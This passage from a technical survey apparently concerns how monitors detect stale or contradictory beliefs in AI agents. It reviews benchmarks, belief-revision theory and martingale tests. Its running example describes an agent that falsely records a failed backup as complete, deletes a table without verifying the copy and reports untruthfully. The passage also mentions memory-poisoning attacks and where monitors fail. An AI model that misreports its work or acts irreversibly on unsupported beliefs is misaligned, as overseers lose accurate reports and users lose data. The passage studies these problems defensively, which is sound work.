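Luo and colleagues tested PoS with and without the check on four benchmarks. ALFWorld has text-based household tasks, and LOCA-Bench has office and data tasks. In RCA-100, the agent looks for the cause of a software failure, and in ClinDiag, it diagnoses patients. The table gives success rates with the check, then without it.

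| Model | ALFWorld | LOCA-Bench | RCA-100 | ClinDiag |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.7-Plus | 88.81% → 73.88% | 56.38% → 44.57% | 38.83% → 31.07% | 45.03% → 44.54% |
| Kimi-K3 | 94.03% → 91.79% | 74.29% → 67.43% | 51.46% → 48.54% | 54.80% → 54.47% |
| GLM-5.3 | 97.01% → 94.78% | 70.86% → 62.67% | 49.51% → 47.57% | 52.15% → 51.49% |

The largest drop was 20 of 134 tasks, on ALFWorld with Qwen. On ClinDiag, the check made a difference of only two to four cases out of 604. Luo and colleagues suggest that the check matters more when the agent must track a changing world. They also found that in many wrong diagnoses, the agent had received correct information but lacked the medical knowledge to interpret it. Such mistakes do not necessarily contradict anything in the log.

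On LOCA-Bench, Kimi and GLM did slightly worse with the written record but no check than with the raw history, where they scored 69.71% and 62.86% respectively.

All these figures measure completed tasks, not the accuracy of the alarms. Luo and colleagues report no precision, recall or false-alarm rate for the Belief Sentinel in the main text or the appendix. The Belief Sentinel could often be wrong and still raise the success rate if the agent ignored most of the bad alarms. A user who wanted to send the alarms to a person would need to know how many there are and how many are correct.

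The check also uses a lot of computation, so some of the gain may come from having the model take a second look, whatever it looks for. On RCA-100 with Qwen, PoS used 1.8 million tokens per case, 5.06 times as many as the agent that worked from the raw history. The checker alone used 822,000 of them, and removing the check reduced token use by 35.6%. With PoS, the share of cases in which the agent identified both the type and the location of the fault rose from 24.27% to 38.83%.

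### Belief trapping

An agent can keep a consistent record and still get nowhere. Luo and colleagues call this belief trapping, and PoS detects it from the last eight updates to the record:

health = 1 − max[P × max(S, R)]

P is the share of gaps open at the start of those eight updates that stayed open throughout. S is the share of updates that brought no progress. R measures how often the relevant part of the record returned to an earlier state. PoS calculates the bracket separately for the two types of gap and uses the larger result. It raises an alarm if health is 0.25 or less.

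Suppose every gap stayed open, seven of the eight updates brought no progress, and the record contained no repetition. Then P = 1, S = 0.875 and R = 0, so health is 0.125 and PoS raises an alarm. If four of the updates had brought progress, health would be 0.5 and PoS would not raise an alarm.

PoS then checks whether the agent has stalled, is repeating itself or is drifting away from its current gap, and adds instructions to address that problem. In one RCA-100 case, an agent couldn't tell whether a slow inventory service was waiting for its database or was itself the problem. PoS instructed it to stop repeating the same action and look for evidence that would distinguish the two explanations. The agent checked processor activity and eventually gave the correct diagnosis.

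On ALFWorld with Qwen, removing trap detection and recovery lowered success to 73.13%, about the same as removing the consistency check did. On ClinDiag, the drop was 2.65 to 3.97 points, much larger than the drop from removing the consistency check. But trapping poorly predicts which runs will fail. PoS detected it in 74% of Kimi's RCA-100 runs and 53% of GLM's, yet Kimi got slightly more of the diagnoses right.

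### Beliefs with verbal probabilities

*Agent-BRACE* (Singh, Khan and colleagues, 2026) attaches one of seven labels to every claim, from "confirmed" down to "doubtful" and "unknown". One model updates the claims, and another chooses an action based on the claims, the goal and the latest observation.

The label "confirmed" means that the agent observed the fact on this turn, and "almost certain" means that it observed the fact earlier and has seen nothing against it since. "Unknown" means that there is no evidence. An agent that followed these rules could not list the UTC assumption as confirmed, because it never observed the time zone. The label would therefore identify the assumption as a weak point, even though no contradiction exposes it.

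During training, a judge scored how well each update handled the new observation:

score = (new facts recorded ÷ all new facts) × (1 − stale claims ÷ all claims)

A stale claim is one that the observation contradicts but the update leaves in place. If the update records three of four new facts and leaves two stale claims among 20, it scores 0.75 × 0.9 = 0.675. A second score compared the claims with the true state of the simulator, so training needed labels even though the finished system runs without them.

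Singh and colleagues tested Agent-BRACE on three kinds of text-based game. Average success was 72.8% with a 3-billion-parameter model and 79.3% with a 4-billion-parameter model, compared with 58.3% and 74.0% for the same models trained to act without stated beliefs. Allowing only the labels "confirmed" and "unknown" reduced success to 68.3% and 65.3%. On cooking tasks, the larger model did worse with stated beliefs (69.0%) than without them (75.5%).

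At least 95% of the claims labeled "confirmed" were true, but so were 68% of those labeled "unknown" early in a run. The Brier score, where lower is better, improved from 0.40 to 0.28 over a run, but assigning 50% to every claim would have scored 0.25. This comparison somewhat understates the model's performance, because Singh and colleagues scored "unknown" as a probability of zero, although the label means only that evidence is missing.

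### Beliefs stored as numbers

Separate labels can't express how claims depend on each other. Suppose a mug is in either the cabinet or the sink, with a 50% probability for each. If an agent treats the two claims as independent, it assigns a 25% probability to the mug being in both places and 25% to it being in neither.

LAMB, a system by Ding, Li and colleagues (2026), in *LAMB*, avoids this by storing whole alternatives. One hypothesis puts the mug in the cabinet and the other puts it in the sink, so neither impossible case gets any probability. The memory combines a shared part, meant for established facts, with eight weighted hypotheses, all in the form of vectors (lists of numbers). After each action, LAMB scores every hypothesis by how well it predicted the result:

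evidence for hypothesis i = log pᵢ(result) − average of log p(result) over all hypotheses

A positive value means the hypothesis predicted the result better than average. LAMB uses these values to update the hypotheses and then recalculates their weights. As in the Kalman innovation test, LAMB learns from the gap between its predictions and its observations.

With an 8-billion-parameter model, LAMB completed 92.5% of ALFWorld tasks within 30 actions and 83.5% of ScienceWorld tasks. PABU, an agent that stores its beliefs as text, completed 86.5% and 61.5%. Gemini 3 Flash, with the full history and no special training, completed 97.5% and 72.5%.

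On ALFWorld, about 20% of PABU's actions retried something that had failed without trying to fix the cause. LAMB never did this. Ding and colleagues explain that text memories usually record that an action happened but often omit that it failed. The note at step 7 has the same flaw.

LAMB's memory is harder for a monitor to inspect because it is a list of numbers, which nobody can read directly. To test what it retained, Ding and colleagues trained a small classifier, or probe, to pick out an earlier observation from four candidates. The probe correctly identified observations from eight steps earlier 98.44% of the time, compared with 25% for guessing. This shows that the information was still in the memory, but not that the agent used it.

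A probe also detects only the kind of belief it was trained to detect. Nobody would train one to find the agent's assumption about time zones without already suspecting that time zones might be a problem. LAMB was also trained on the simulator's true states, and a company migrating its database has no equivalent.

### A belief record for the migration run

A monitor could keep a simple record of the migration run without showing it to the agent. The table shows the record's main entries at three points, the last at step 80, shortly before the final report. The percentages are those assumed earlier for a careful reader of the log.

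| Step | What the agent takes to be true | Where the belief comes from | What the log supports |
|---|---|---|---|
| 7 | The backup is complete. | The agent's own note | About 2%, after the error message at step 6 |
| 7 | The timestamps are in UTC. | An assumption | About 70%, with no direct evidence |
| 45 | The backup is complete. | Carried over from step 7 | Still about 2% |
| 45 | The timestamps are in UTC. | Carried over | Still about 70% |
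| 45 | There is less free disk space than before. | An observation at step 45 | Correct |
| 45 | Nobody has compared the row counts yet. | The plan at step 31 | Correct, so this gap is open |
| 80 | The backup is complete. | Carried over from step 7 | Still about 2% |
| 80 | The timestamps are in UTC. | Carried over | Still about 70% |
| 80 | The old table is gone. | The deletion at step 58 | Correct |
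| 80 | The new table is complete. | Implied by the deletion | Unknown, because the agent never compared the tables |

The monitor infers the last entry from the deletion, not from anything the agent wrote. This inference could be wrong, since the agent may have forgotten to check. The source column shows that the backup belief at step 80 rests only on the note from step 7.

The record would have been most useful just before step 58. A monitor that looked up the backup and the row counts then would have found one claim that the log contradicts and one check still to do. It would also have had to recognize that the newer figure for free disk space replaces the older one rather than contradicting it.

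## Telling a contradiction from a justified change

The agent in the migration run reports two different figures for free disk space, and both are correct. It also writes an incorrect note about the backup, which differs from the tool's error message. A program that only compares values would flag both differences.

Two claims can differ for four reasons. The world may have changed between them. New evidence may have led the agent to correct an earlier mistake. The claims may concern different things, such as the old table and the new one. Or the agent may have made an error that it hasn't noticed. Only an unnoticed error leaves a false belief in place, but a correction still deserves attention, because the agent may have acted on the mistake before fixing it.

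### Four questions for a pair of claims

Suppose an agent reported 400 gigabytes of free disk space at step 20 and 250 at step 45. A monitor can sort most pairs of conflicting claims into contradictions and justified changes by checking whether the claims concern the same thing, whether they describe the same time, whether the thing could have changed in between, and whether the log contains evidence that it did.

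| Question | Disk space, steps 20 and 45 | Backup, steps 6 and 7 |
|---|---|---|
| Same thing? | Yes | Yes, both describe the result of one backup command |
| Same time? | No | Yes, the note describes the result that the tool has just returned |
| Could it have changed? | Yes, writing files uses space | Only through another backup, and the agent didn't run one |
| Evidence for a change? | Yes, the agent copied the records | None |
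| Result | Legitimate revision | Error |

The explanation has to fit the size of the change. Copying the records accounts for the whole drop if they take up about 150 gigabytes, but if they take up only 10, something else is also filling the disk.

In the backup example, if the agent had run the tool again at step 12 and succeeded, the final report would be true, and the second attempt would explain why the report differs from the error message. The note at step 7 would still have been wrong when the agent wrote it.

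Evidence for a change is often incomplete. *Where Do Deep-Research Agents Go Wrong?* (2026) presents an auditing system that lists an agent's important claims and grades the support for each as direct, weak, missing or conflicting. On that scale, the lower disk figure has direct support, the UTC assumption has none, and the backup note has conflicting evidence. Missing evidence is a reason to run a query rather than raise an alarm, since the log doesn't show every change.

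*TRAJDEBUG* counts a wrong claim as fixed only if the agent explicitly retracts or corrects it. After a web page or tool fails, the agent has changed strategy only if it recognizes the problem and tries a different route. Reloading the page or repeating the same call doesn't count.

The user's goal can change too. *DynaRev* (2026) tests web agents whose instructions change partway through a task. A judge reads up to three actions after each change to see whether the agent has adapted. A monitor that compared those actions with the original instructions would flag agents that correctly followed the new ones.

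### When a fact held and when the agent recorded it

*TOKI* (Wang, 2026) turns the questions about identity and time into an exact rule for agent memory. It stores each fact as a subject, a predicate and an object, such as (backup, status, failed), with two time periods. Valid time is when the fact held in the world, and system time is when the memory treated it as current. Two facts contradict each other if they have the same subject and predicate, different objects, and overlapping valid times.

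The rule works only if the predicate can have only one value at a time. In Wang's example, a memory lists a patient's medication as penicillin from March, and a later entry lists it as amoxicillin. A patient can take two medicines at once, so these entries conflict only if the predicate means something like "the one antibiotic currently prescribed".

The result also depends on when a fact's valid time ends, which an agent rarely states. If the monitor treats "400 gigabytes free" as true until further notice, it will flag the figure from step 45 as a contradiction and raise a false alarm. To avoid this, the monitor must end the fact's valid time as soon as the agent runs a command that could change the amount of free disk space.

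Keeping the two times separate makes it possible to distinguish a change in the world from a corrected mistake. Suppose the agent looks for the backup at step 60 and finds nothing. The memory could record this in two ways:

| Entry | Valid from | Recorded at | Meaning |
|---|---|---|---|
| No backup exists | Step 60 | Step 60 | There was a backup, and it has disappeared |
| No backup exists | Step 6 | Step 60 | There never was one, and the agent's earlier claim was wrong |

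The error message supports the second version. A memory with only one timestamp could not express the difference.

TOKI then decides which fact to keep, using one of four rules from existing memory systems: keep the latest fact, keep the one with more support, wait for outside confirmation, or follow a fixed policy. It moves the rejected fact to an audit record, so a monitor can still see what the agent used to believe.

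If a language model makes the choice, it may decide differently when asked again. If a judge picks one of two claims with probability p, two independent attempts will disagree with probability 2p(1 − p), which is 18% for p = 0.9. TOKI stores the first verdict and reuses it. None of the deployed systems that Wang audited did this. Reusing the verdict makes the decision repeatable, but it also preserves any mistake.

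### The newest claim is not always right

In the migration run, keeping the latest fact would replace a true claim with a false one, because the agent wrote "backup complete" one step after the error message.

*When Does Belief-Based Agent Memory Help?* (Singh, 2026) compared keeping the latest claim with a memory that stores a probability for each possible value and gives reliable sources more weight. On a subset of ordinary conversations, the probabilities made no difference because people rarely contradicted themselves with unreliable information. On a test built around contradictory and outdated claims, the weighted memory scored 100, keeping the latest claim scored 67, and a language model that read the raw memories scored 90.

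The weights in that test came from the wording of each claim, such as whether the speaker sounded certain. That would not help with the backup, because "backup complete" sounds certain. Singh found the same weakness when testing deliberate attacks, where a confidently worded false claim received a reliability of 0.96. Singh's solution is to score the source separately and use the lower of the two scores:

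trust = min(trust in the source, trust in the wording)

If a monitor gave an agent's unsupported notes a source score of 0.3, the note "backup complete" could never score higher than 0.3. With this rule, attackers who flooded the memory with repeated false claims succeeded 0% of the time, compared with 100% against simple memories. The defense requires tracking each claim's source from one summary to the next, which Singh describes but did not build.

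### Minimal change and recorded reasons

Once an agent accepts that the backup failed, it has to decide which of its other beliefs to change. The classic theory of this problem is AGM belief revision, named after Alchourrón, Gärdenfors and Makinson, who published *On the Logic of Theory Change* in 1985. Its guiding principle is minimal change, which means giving up only as much as the new information requires. In symbols, revising a set of beliefs K to include a new statement p takes two steps:

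K * p = (K ÷ ¬p) + p

The first step, K ÷ ¬p, removes just enough from K that it no longer implies that p is false. The second step adds p and whatever follows from it. If K was already compatible with p, the first step removes nothing.

If p is "no backup exists", an agent that accepts p must drop "backup complete", but it has no reason to change its figure for disk space. A monitor can look for too little change, such as still relying on the backup, and for more change than the evidence supports, such as also abandoning the correct disk figure.

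However, minimal change can leave too much in place. Suppose the agent also believes "we can roll back if needed", and its only reason was the backup. That belief doesn't logically contradict "no backup exists", since there might be another way to roll back, so the principle doesn't require the agent to give it up.

Truth maintenance systems, such as the one Doyle described in *A Truth Maintenance System* (1979), handle this by storing the reasons for each belief. When a reason fails, the system withdraws the beliefs that have no other support. It would withdraw the agent's belief "We can roll back" unless the agent had also taken a snapshot of the database, which would still support it.

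De Kleer's version, in *An Assumption-Based TMS* (1986), labels each belief with the sets of assumptions under which it holds. In the migration run, every converted timestamp would carry the label "assuming UTC". The label wouldn't reveal the mistake, but anyone who questioned the assumption could use it to find the records to recalculate.

### Withdrawing what rested on an old belief

*PACMI* (Wang, Liu and colleagues, 2026) applies this idea to memories written in ordinary language. It links each memory to the claims that memory supports and to the decisions based on those claims. When new evidence arrives, a language model judges whether it replaces or contradicts an existing memory, and a program then follows the links from that memory.

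For example, an agent recommends a hotel because it remembers that rooms are available, and then learns that the hotel is sold out. PACMI marks the old memory as superseded, the claim that depended on it as needing verification, and the recommendation as history. Unrelated memories stay active, even if they contain similar words.

PACMI keeps the original text of every memory, and it answered all the questions about the past correctly. An alternative that had a language model rewrite outdated memories answered 42% of them correctly.

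On a test with 300 questions, PACMI made 3 errors and the best alternative made 29. Much of that advantage came from a separate step that checks whether a question assumes an outdated fact. When PACMI no longer withdrew dependent claims, its errors rose only from 3 to 11, a difference that could be due to chance (p = 0.057). Each case had just six older memories, so the model usually saw the new evidence next to the claims it affected.

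Wang and colleagues also gave PACMI the correct links between memories, which a monitor would have to work out from the log. Every case involved a real change in the world, so they did not test PACMI on memories that had been wrong from the start, like the note at step 7.

### Changes that nobody announces

New information often makes an old belief false without mentioning it. *STALE* (Chao, Bai and colleagues, May 2026) contains 400 scenarios built around such cases. In one, a user says they cycle to work every day, and months later says they have broken a leg. A good assistant should infer that the user has stopped cycling, even though the user never says so.

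Half of the scenarios involve two statements about the same fact, such as living in Seattle and later setting up utilities for a new apartment in Portland. In the other half, a change in one fact affects another, as with the broken leg. The researchers hid the two statements in conversation histories of up to 150,000 tokens. For each scenario, they asked directly whether the old fact still held, asked a second question that assumed it did, and then asked for help that depended on the new situation.

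The table shows the share of correct responses, averaged over the two kinds of scenario.

| System | Asked directly | Question assumes the old fact | Help depends on the new fact | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 80.5% | 22.0% | 63.0% | 55.2% |
| Qwen3.5-27B | 59.0% | 3.8% | 31.0% | 31.3% |
| GPT-5.4 | 22.0% | 2.0% | 23.0% | 15.7% |
| GPT-4o-mini | 19.8% | 0.0% | 6.3% | 8.7% |
| GPT-4o-mini with CUPMEM | 90.0% | 76.5% | 37.5% | 68.0% |

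The models date from early 2026 or before, so current ones may do better. But given this pattern, a monitor is more likely to uncover an outdated belief by asking the agent "Is the backup still there?" than "Which folder should I restore the backup from?"

CUPMEM, a prototype by Chao and colleagues, checks old memories whenever new information arrives, and marks each as current, outdated, replaced or unknown. It also searches for facts that the change might affect indirectly. Most memory systems don't do this well. LightMem, for example, retrieved the relevant old memory in 60.5% of cases when the new information arrived, but marked only 3.3% of those memories for updating.

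STALE is about users' lives, but agents face the same problem with their tasks. For example, a cleanup script that an agent runs to delete large files may delete a backup without naming it. A monitor that looked only for explicit contradictions would miss the deletion. Detecting it would require information about what the script does, which is the kind of knowledge needed to answer the third question in the procedure.

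### Evidence or drift

A change of belief needs a reason. BeliefShift, a benchmark of 2,400 simulated series of conversations, measures how well a model's updates follow the evidence. Myakala, Agrawal and Manche (2026), in *BeliefShift*, had models estimate a user's opinions after each conversation and calculated an Evidence Sensitivity Index:

ESI = (share of conversations with new evidence in which the estimate moved) − (share of conversations without new evidence in which it moved)

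A change in the model's estimate counts as an update if it exceeds a set threshold. A model that updated in 80% of the conversations with new evidence and 20% of those without it would score 0.6, while one that updated equally often in both would score zero.

With access to earlier conversations, Claude 3.5 Sonnet scored 0.63, GPT-4o scored 0.42 and the small LLaMA-3 8B scored 0.19. All seven models tested date from 2024. The index concerns the user's beliefs, so these scores don't show how well the models revise their own beliefs about a task.

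A monitor could calculate a similar index for an agent's beliefs about its task, but it would first have to identify which steps brought relevant evidence. BeliefShift didn't have this problem because it scheduled which conversations would introduce new evidence. The index also ignores the direction of a change, so an agent that read the backup error and became much more confident in the backup would count as responding to evidence.

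### Tools that judge conflict

A trajectory with 1,000 claims contains 499,500 pairs of claims, so even a small error rate produces many errors, and asking a large language model about every pair would be expensive. An entailment classifier is cheaper. It is a small model that takes two sentences and estimates whether the first implies the second, contradicts it or does neither.

In *Privacy Washing*, Brackin (2026) used both tools to look for privacy policies that make a promise in one place and describe a conflicting practice in another. In a pilot, the classifier flagged 71 of 1,138 pairs. One reviewer called 45 of the 71 genuine contradictions, 19 borderline and 7 false alarms. A panel of three language models dismissed 57 of the 71, including at least 31 that the reviewer had called genuine.

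The panel confirmed 126 pairs, and 112 of them had scored below the classifier's threshold, many at exactly zero. The two tools therefore agreed on only 14 of the 183 pairs that either one flagged. Nobody checked the 112 pairs that only the panel confirmed in the same way, so the pilot doesn't show which tool was more accurate. The pilot also used an earlier version of the system, which compared whole passages instead of single statements.

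In the later version, many disagreements arose because the statements were about different things. The classifier gave a contradiction score of 0.9997 to a pair in which Roblox promised not to share video data and said that it shared usernames and email addresses with event hosts. All three judges rejected this as a contradiction. Brackin also filtered the pairs from one set of policies by who acts, what they do with the data and under what conditions, which removed 71.9% of the pairs before classification.

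Such filters can also remove real conflicts. One filter discarded pairs in which the policy seemed to allow an exception. The judges had already seen 30 of these pairs and confirmed 8 (26.7%) as real conflicts, compared with 9.5% of the pairs that passed every filter.

*LegalWiz* (2025) tested a classifier and a language-model judge on contradictions within legal documents. The classifier caught 81.6% of them, but only 37.3% of its alarms were correct. The judge caught 76.3%, and 74.4% of its alarms were correct. Combining the two gave 92.0% accuracy. *Reasoning Error from Known Fact* (2026) tested entailment judges on steps in mathematical reasoning. Their contradiction verdicts had high precision, and most of their mistakes came from calling a related pair neutral. The reference answers came from GPT-4.1 rather than people.

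These results may not carry over to agents. The clauses of a privacy policy all apply at the same time, so a change in the world can't explain a conflict between them. If a classifier is given only "400 gigabytes free" and "250 gigabytes free", it can't account for the table the agent copied in between. A monitor should therefore establish when each claim applied before it uses a classifier, or give a judge the commands that ran between the two claims.

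### Reporting an error without making it

In *A Contradiction Judge Counted Reported Teammate Errors as Hallucinations* (Rodrigues, 2026), three agents planned a trip together, and Rodrigues gave the booking agent the wrong destination. When every agent could read the others' messages, a judge's hallucination score rose from 0.289 to 0.554. An earlier version of the study had interpreted a similar rise as false information spreading through the team.

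The judge flagged any mention of a wrong value, even in a sentence that correctly reported the error. If the task said Barcelona, it would flag "the booking record lists Lisbon, but the task says Barcelona". Rodrigues had three other language models relabel 1,832 messages, separating what an agent asserted from what it attributed to someone else. With these labels, sharing messages changed the score by −0.02, which is indistinguishable from zero. Of 50 messages from the other two agents, none asserted the wrong destination and 49 attributed it to another source.

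Later runs gave mixed results, including a small increase under one way of counting, and no human has checked the labels yet. The original judge also compared messages with known facts, which a label-free monitor doesn't have, but the same confusion could easily arise when comparing claims within one log. An agent that writes "my earlier note says the backup is complete, but the tool reported an error" is correcting itself, and a monitor should not count its restatement of the earlier note as a new false claim.

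### Conflicts that no single reader sees

Even a good judge can't find a conflict if it receives only one of the two claims. *Multi-Agent Memory Inconsistency* (Zhang, Yu and colleagues, November 2026) studied this by planting 73 numerical conflicts in collections of legal documents, such as two different revenue figures for the same company and year. Agents had to review the documents and report any problems. Sometimes one agent read everything, and sometimes a lead agent had to divide the documents among workers and rely on their reports.

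Across three models, the teams came across both figures more often than a single agent did (68.7% of cases versus 50.2%), but they flagged fewer of the conflicts (13.2% versus 16.2%).

Most of the loss occurred when workers reported to the lead. They passed on both figures for only 35.2% of the pairs they had collectively found. A revenue figure looks unremarkable to a worker who hasn't seen the other one, so the worker may leave it out. The team flagged 34.2% of the conflicts when one worker had read both figures, compared with 22.5% for the single agent on the same cases. It flagged 10.0% when different workers had read them, compared with 18.9% for the single agent.

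The lead often missed conflicts even when it received both figures. It flagged 72.2% of them when both figures came from the same worker, but only 17.1% when they came from different workers. Some of that gap may arise because the conflicts that end up split between workers are harder to find. Teams did best, at 24.2%, when the lead could also read the documents and decide whether to use workers. The study covers only planted numerical conflicts.

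A monitor that divides a long log into sections could lose conflicts in the same way. If one reader summarizes steps 1 to 50 and another summarizes steps 51 to 100, neither sees both the error message at step 6 and the final report. The first summary might leave out the error, especially since the agent wrote in its next note that the backup succeeded. Extracting claims from every section into one shared list would help, provided the extractor keeps claims that look unimportant on their own and something then compares them across sections.

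## Testing beliefs stated as probabilities

Suppose an agent puts the chance that its migration script works at 70%, and fifteen steps later at 40%. Each figure could be right given what the agent knew at the time, so the two don't contradict each other the way "backup complete" contradicts an error message. But if an agent uses evidence properly, its beliefs change in a certain pattern, and a monitor can look for departures from that pattern without knowing whether the script works.

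### Why the next change should be unpredictable

Let b_t be the probability that an agent gives to a claim A at step t, after the history h_t. If the agent follows the rules of probability, then

E[b_{t+1} | h_t] = b_t

The left side is the average of the beliefs the agent might hold after its next observation, weighted by how likely each observation is. Statisticians call this the martingale property. It takes one line to prove. If the next observation is o, the new belief is P(A | h_t, o), so the average is

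Σ P(o | h_t) × P(A | h_t, o) = Σ P(A and o | h_t) = P(A | h_t) = b_t

where the sums run over every possible observation.

Suppose the agent at 70% is about to run a test that will move its estimate to either 90% or 40%. If p is the probability the agent gives to the good result, the property requires 0.9p + 0.4(1 − p) = 0.7, so p must be 0.6. If the agent instead gave the good result an 80% chance, its expected estimate after the test would be 80%, and it should have raised its estimate to 80% before running the test.

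The property applies only to claims whose truth doesn't change. An agent that plans to delete a table can reasonably expect to become less confident that the table exists. A monitor should therefore query the agent about a fixed event, such as whether the backup at step 6 succeeded, rather than whether a backup exists now.

### The Martingale Score

A single move from 70% to 90% is compatible with the property, so a test needs many changes. He, Shirado and colleagues (2025), in *Martingale Score*, collect pairs of earlier and later beliefs and fit a straight line to them:

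change in belief = β₀ + β₁ × earlier belief + error

The slope β₁, called the Martingale Score, should be close to zero for a rational agent. With a slope of 0.1, the average change in a belief of 80% is 6 percentage points higher than in a belief of 20%, so high probabilities tend to rise relative to low ones whatever the evidence. He et al. call this belief entrenchment. A negative slope suggests over-reaction, since an agent that changes its belief too much after one piece of evidence tends to move back after the next.

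The tests covered six models, including GPT-4o, DeepSeek R1 and Llama 4 Maverick, all now more than a year old. The models forecast events, gave opinions on contested statements from the Reddit forum r/ChangeMyView, and decided whether a conference should accept a paper, given its abstract and reviews. They either reasoned step by step or debated copies of themselves. With step-by-step reasoning, the score was positive in 51 of 54 combinations of model, task and prompt.

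| Task | Average score, step-by-step reasoning | Relation to accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Forecasting | 0.037 | Scores further from zero went with worse forecasts |
| Paper acceptance | 0.086 | None demonstrated |
| Contested opinions | 0.103 | No correct answers to compare with |

These scores are per reasoning step, so the effect can build up over a long chain of reasoning. Telling the models to consider that they might be wrong barely helped, lowering the average score from 0.075 to 0.072. Debate did better on forecasting, where 12 of the 18 scores were slightly negative and none differed significantly from zero.

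On forecasting questions, step-by-step setups with a Martingale Score near zero had a Brier score slightly below 0.25, the score for always answering 50%. Setups with a Martingale Score of about 0.04 did worse than always answering 50%. The comparison is between whole setups, each with more than 100 questions, so it doesn't show that the Martingale Score can identify which individual forecasts are wrong. He and colleagues found no such relation for paper acceptance, and suggest this is because acceptance decisions are noisy.

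It is also unclear whose beliefs the score measures. GPT-4o read each chain of reasoning and assigned a probability after every step, but it was instructed to give its own assessment as an independent observer. The numbers therefore measure how far the reasoning would move a reader, which may differ from the confidence of the model that wrote it. Other judges and two human raters gave similar numbers, with correlations between 0.72 and 0.88, but they were doing the same task, so their agreement does not show that the numbers match that model's own confidence.

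### Movement and uncertainty

In *Belief Movement, Uncertainty Reduction, and Rational Updating*, Augenblick and Rabin (2021) derived another test from the same property. They measure movement as the sum of the squared changes in belief. They measure the uncertainty of a belief b as b(1 − b), which is largest at 50% and zero at 0% and 100%. For a rational agent, expected movement equals the expected reduction in uncertainty. The agent at 70%, for example, starts with an uncertainty of 0.7 × 0.3 = 0.21.

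| Next belief | Chance | Movement | Reduction in uncertainty |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 60% | 0.04 | 0.21 − 0.09 = 0.12 |
| 40% | 40% | 0.09 | 0.21 − 0.24 = −0.03 |
| Weighted average | | 0.06 | 0.06 |

The equality holds in general because, for a single step,

movement − reduction = (2b_t − 1)(b_t − b_{t+1})

The first factor is fixed before the change happens, and the second averages to zero by the martingale property. Too much movement means beliefs tend to fall back toward 50%, so the agent keeps changing its mind without becoming surer. Too little movement means the agent becomes sure too easily. The test can't detect errors in a step that starts at exactly 50%, because the difference is always zero there.

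People fail this test too. Augenblick and Rabin applied it to more than 3,000 forecasters who predicted nearly 300 geopolitical events, and found that the forecasters' beliefs moved 20% more than their uncertainty fell.

Unlike the Martingale Score, this test can sometimes reject a single run. A rational agent that starts at 50% has at most a 5% chance of total movement above 2.07. An agent that drops from 50% to 20% and then swings between 20% and 80% passes that limit on its sixth swing. Low movement isn't enough to reject a single run, because a rational agent can become certain with almost no movement. For example, if a long copying job has a 50% chance of crashing, each minute without a crash slightly raises the agent's confidence that the job will finish. If it does finish, the agent has gone from 50% to 100% in steps so small that their squares add up to almost zero.

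### When noise looks like irrationality

Both tests need exact probabilities, which a monitor usually has to estimate from text. Suppose the agent's real belief stays at 70%, but a judge reads it as 80% at one step and 70% at the next, so the belief seems to have fallen. Over many steps, readings tend to fall after one that is too high and rise after one that is too low, which produces a negative slope.

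Akke, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Sequential Decision Making Under Uncertainty in Biochemical Domains*, worked out the size of this effect. For a perfectly rational agent, the measured slope tends toward

−σ² / (V + σ²)

where V is the variance of the true beliefs and σ² is the variance of the noise. If true beliefs have a standard deviation of 0.2 and the noise has one of 0.1, the slope is −0.01/0.05 = −0.2. Noise also adds 2σ² to the measured movement at each step, so both tests wrongly point to over-reaction.

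To correct the slope, Akke and colleagues use the reading from one step earlier:

corrected slope = Cov(b_{t+1} − b_t, b_{t−1}) / Cov(b_t, b_{t−1})

The noise in b_{t−1} doesn't appear in the change from b_t to b_{t+1}, so it no longer creates a false relation between b_{t−1} and that change. The correction for movement uses an estimate of the noise from consecutive changes. A reading that is too high adds to the change before it and subtracts from the change after it, so noise pushes neighboring changes in opposite directions. In 300 simulated campaigns by a rational agent, the corrections changed the slope from −0.035 to 0.002 and excess movement from 0.024 to −0.001.

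They then applied the corrected tests to five models, including GPT-5.4 and Claude Sonnet 4.6. Over ten rounds, the models chose laboratory experiments for tasks such as improving a protein and finding the best ingredients for a chemical reaction, and the researchers looked up each result in published data. After every round, a judge read the model's reasoning and estimated the probability that each option, such as a particular solvent, belonged to the best combination.

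All five models over-reacted. Their beliefs moved about three times as much after the first results as in later rounds. The correction for movement treats every reversal as noise, even when an agent over-reacted and then corrected itself, so it probably understates over-reaction.

However, the correction assumes that the judge's errors average out to zero. The estimated beliefs had Brier scores of about 0.30, worse than answering 50% every time, so either the models or the judge overstated the models' confidence. A judge that consistently exaggerates would make a sensible model appear to overreact. Akke and colleagues got the same result when they inferred beliefs from the experiments the models chose, which makes exaggeration by the judge a less likely explanation.

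The finding seems to conflict with the entrenchment that He and colleagues reported, but the laboratory agents received new data in every round, while the models in the earlier study mostly had only their own reasoning to go on. Independent noise can't explain the earlier result, because it lowers the slope and most of the scores in that study were positive.

### Beliefs that change without new evidence

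A model's own output contains no new information about the world, so on average it shouldn't change what the model believes. Falck, Wang and Holmes (2024), in *Is In-Context Learning in Large Language Models Bayesian?*, tested this on models from Llama 2 to GPT-4. They showed each model the results of 50 flips of a biased coin and had it generate more. The share of heads mostly stayed steady when the models generated 25 flips, with GPT-4 as the main exception, but drifted more often when they generated 100. In a similar test with numbers drawn from a bell curve, every model except GPT-3.5 clearly failed.

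In *From Drift to Coherence*, Kim, Lee and colleagues (2026) moved the test to ordinary multiple-choice questions. They had two small open models, Llama 3.1 8B and OLMo 3 7B, answer the same question repeatedly with their earlier answers in view. They took the probability of each option directly from the network, which avoids the noise a judge would add. The average probabilities drifted over roughly the first five answers and then settled.

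The researchers found two ways to reduce the early drift. They could add a few "seed" answers, which the model had given separately, to the prompt, or train the model so that its early probabilities matched its later ones. The table gives Llama's results on a common-sense test. Calibration error is the average gap between how confident the model was and how often it was right.

| Method | Accuracy | Calibration error |
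|---|---|---|
| Repeated answers | 50.0% | 0.127 |
| Repeated answers with five seeds | 78.0% | 0.197 |
| Five seeds and extra training | 77.0% | 0.067 |
| One direct answer | 78.0% | 0.107 |

On this test, seeding made the beliefs steadier but worsened their calibration, although it improved calibration on the two other tests. Kim and colleagues conclude that the martingale property is necessary for rational updating but doesn't guarantee well-calibrated beliefs. They warn that their training steadies a model's beliefs whether or not they are true.

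A monitor that keeps asking an agent the same question could run into this effect. The answers may stop changing because the agent is reading its earlier answers. In that case, their agreement adds no evidence that the backup finished, just as repeating "backup complete" ten times would add none.

### How many updates the tests need

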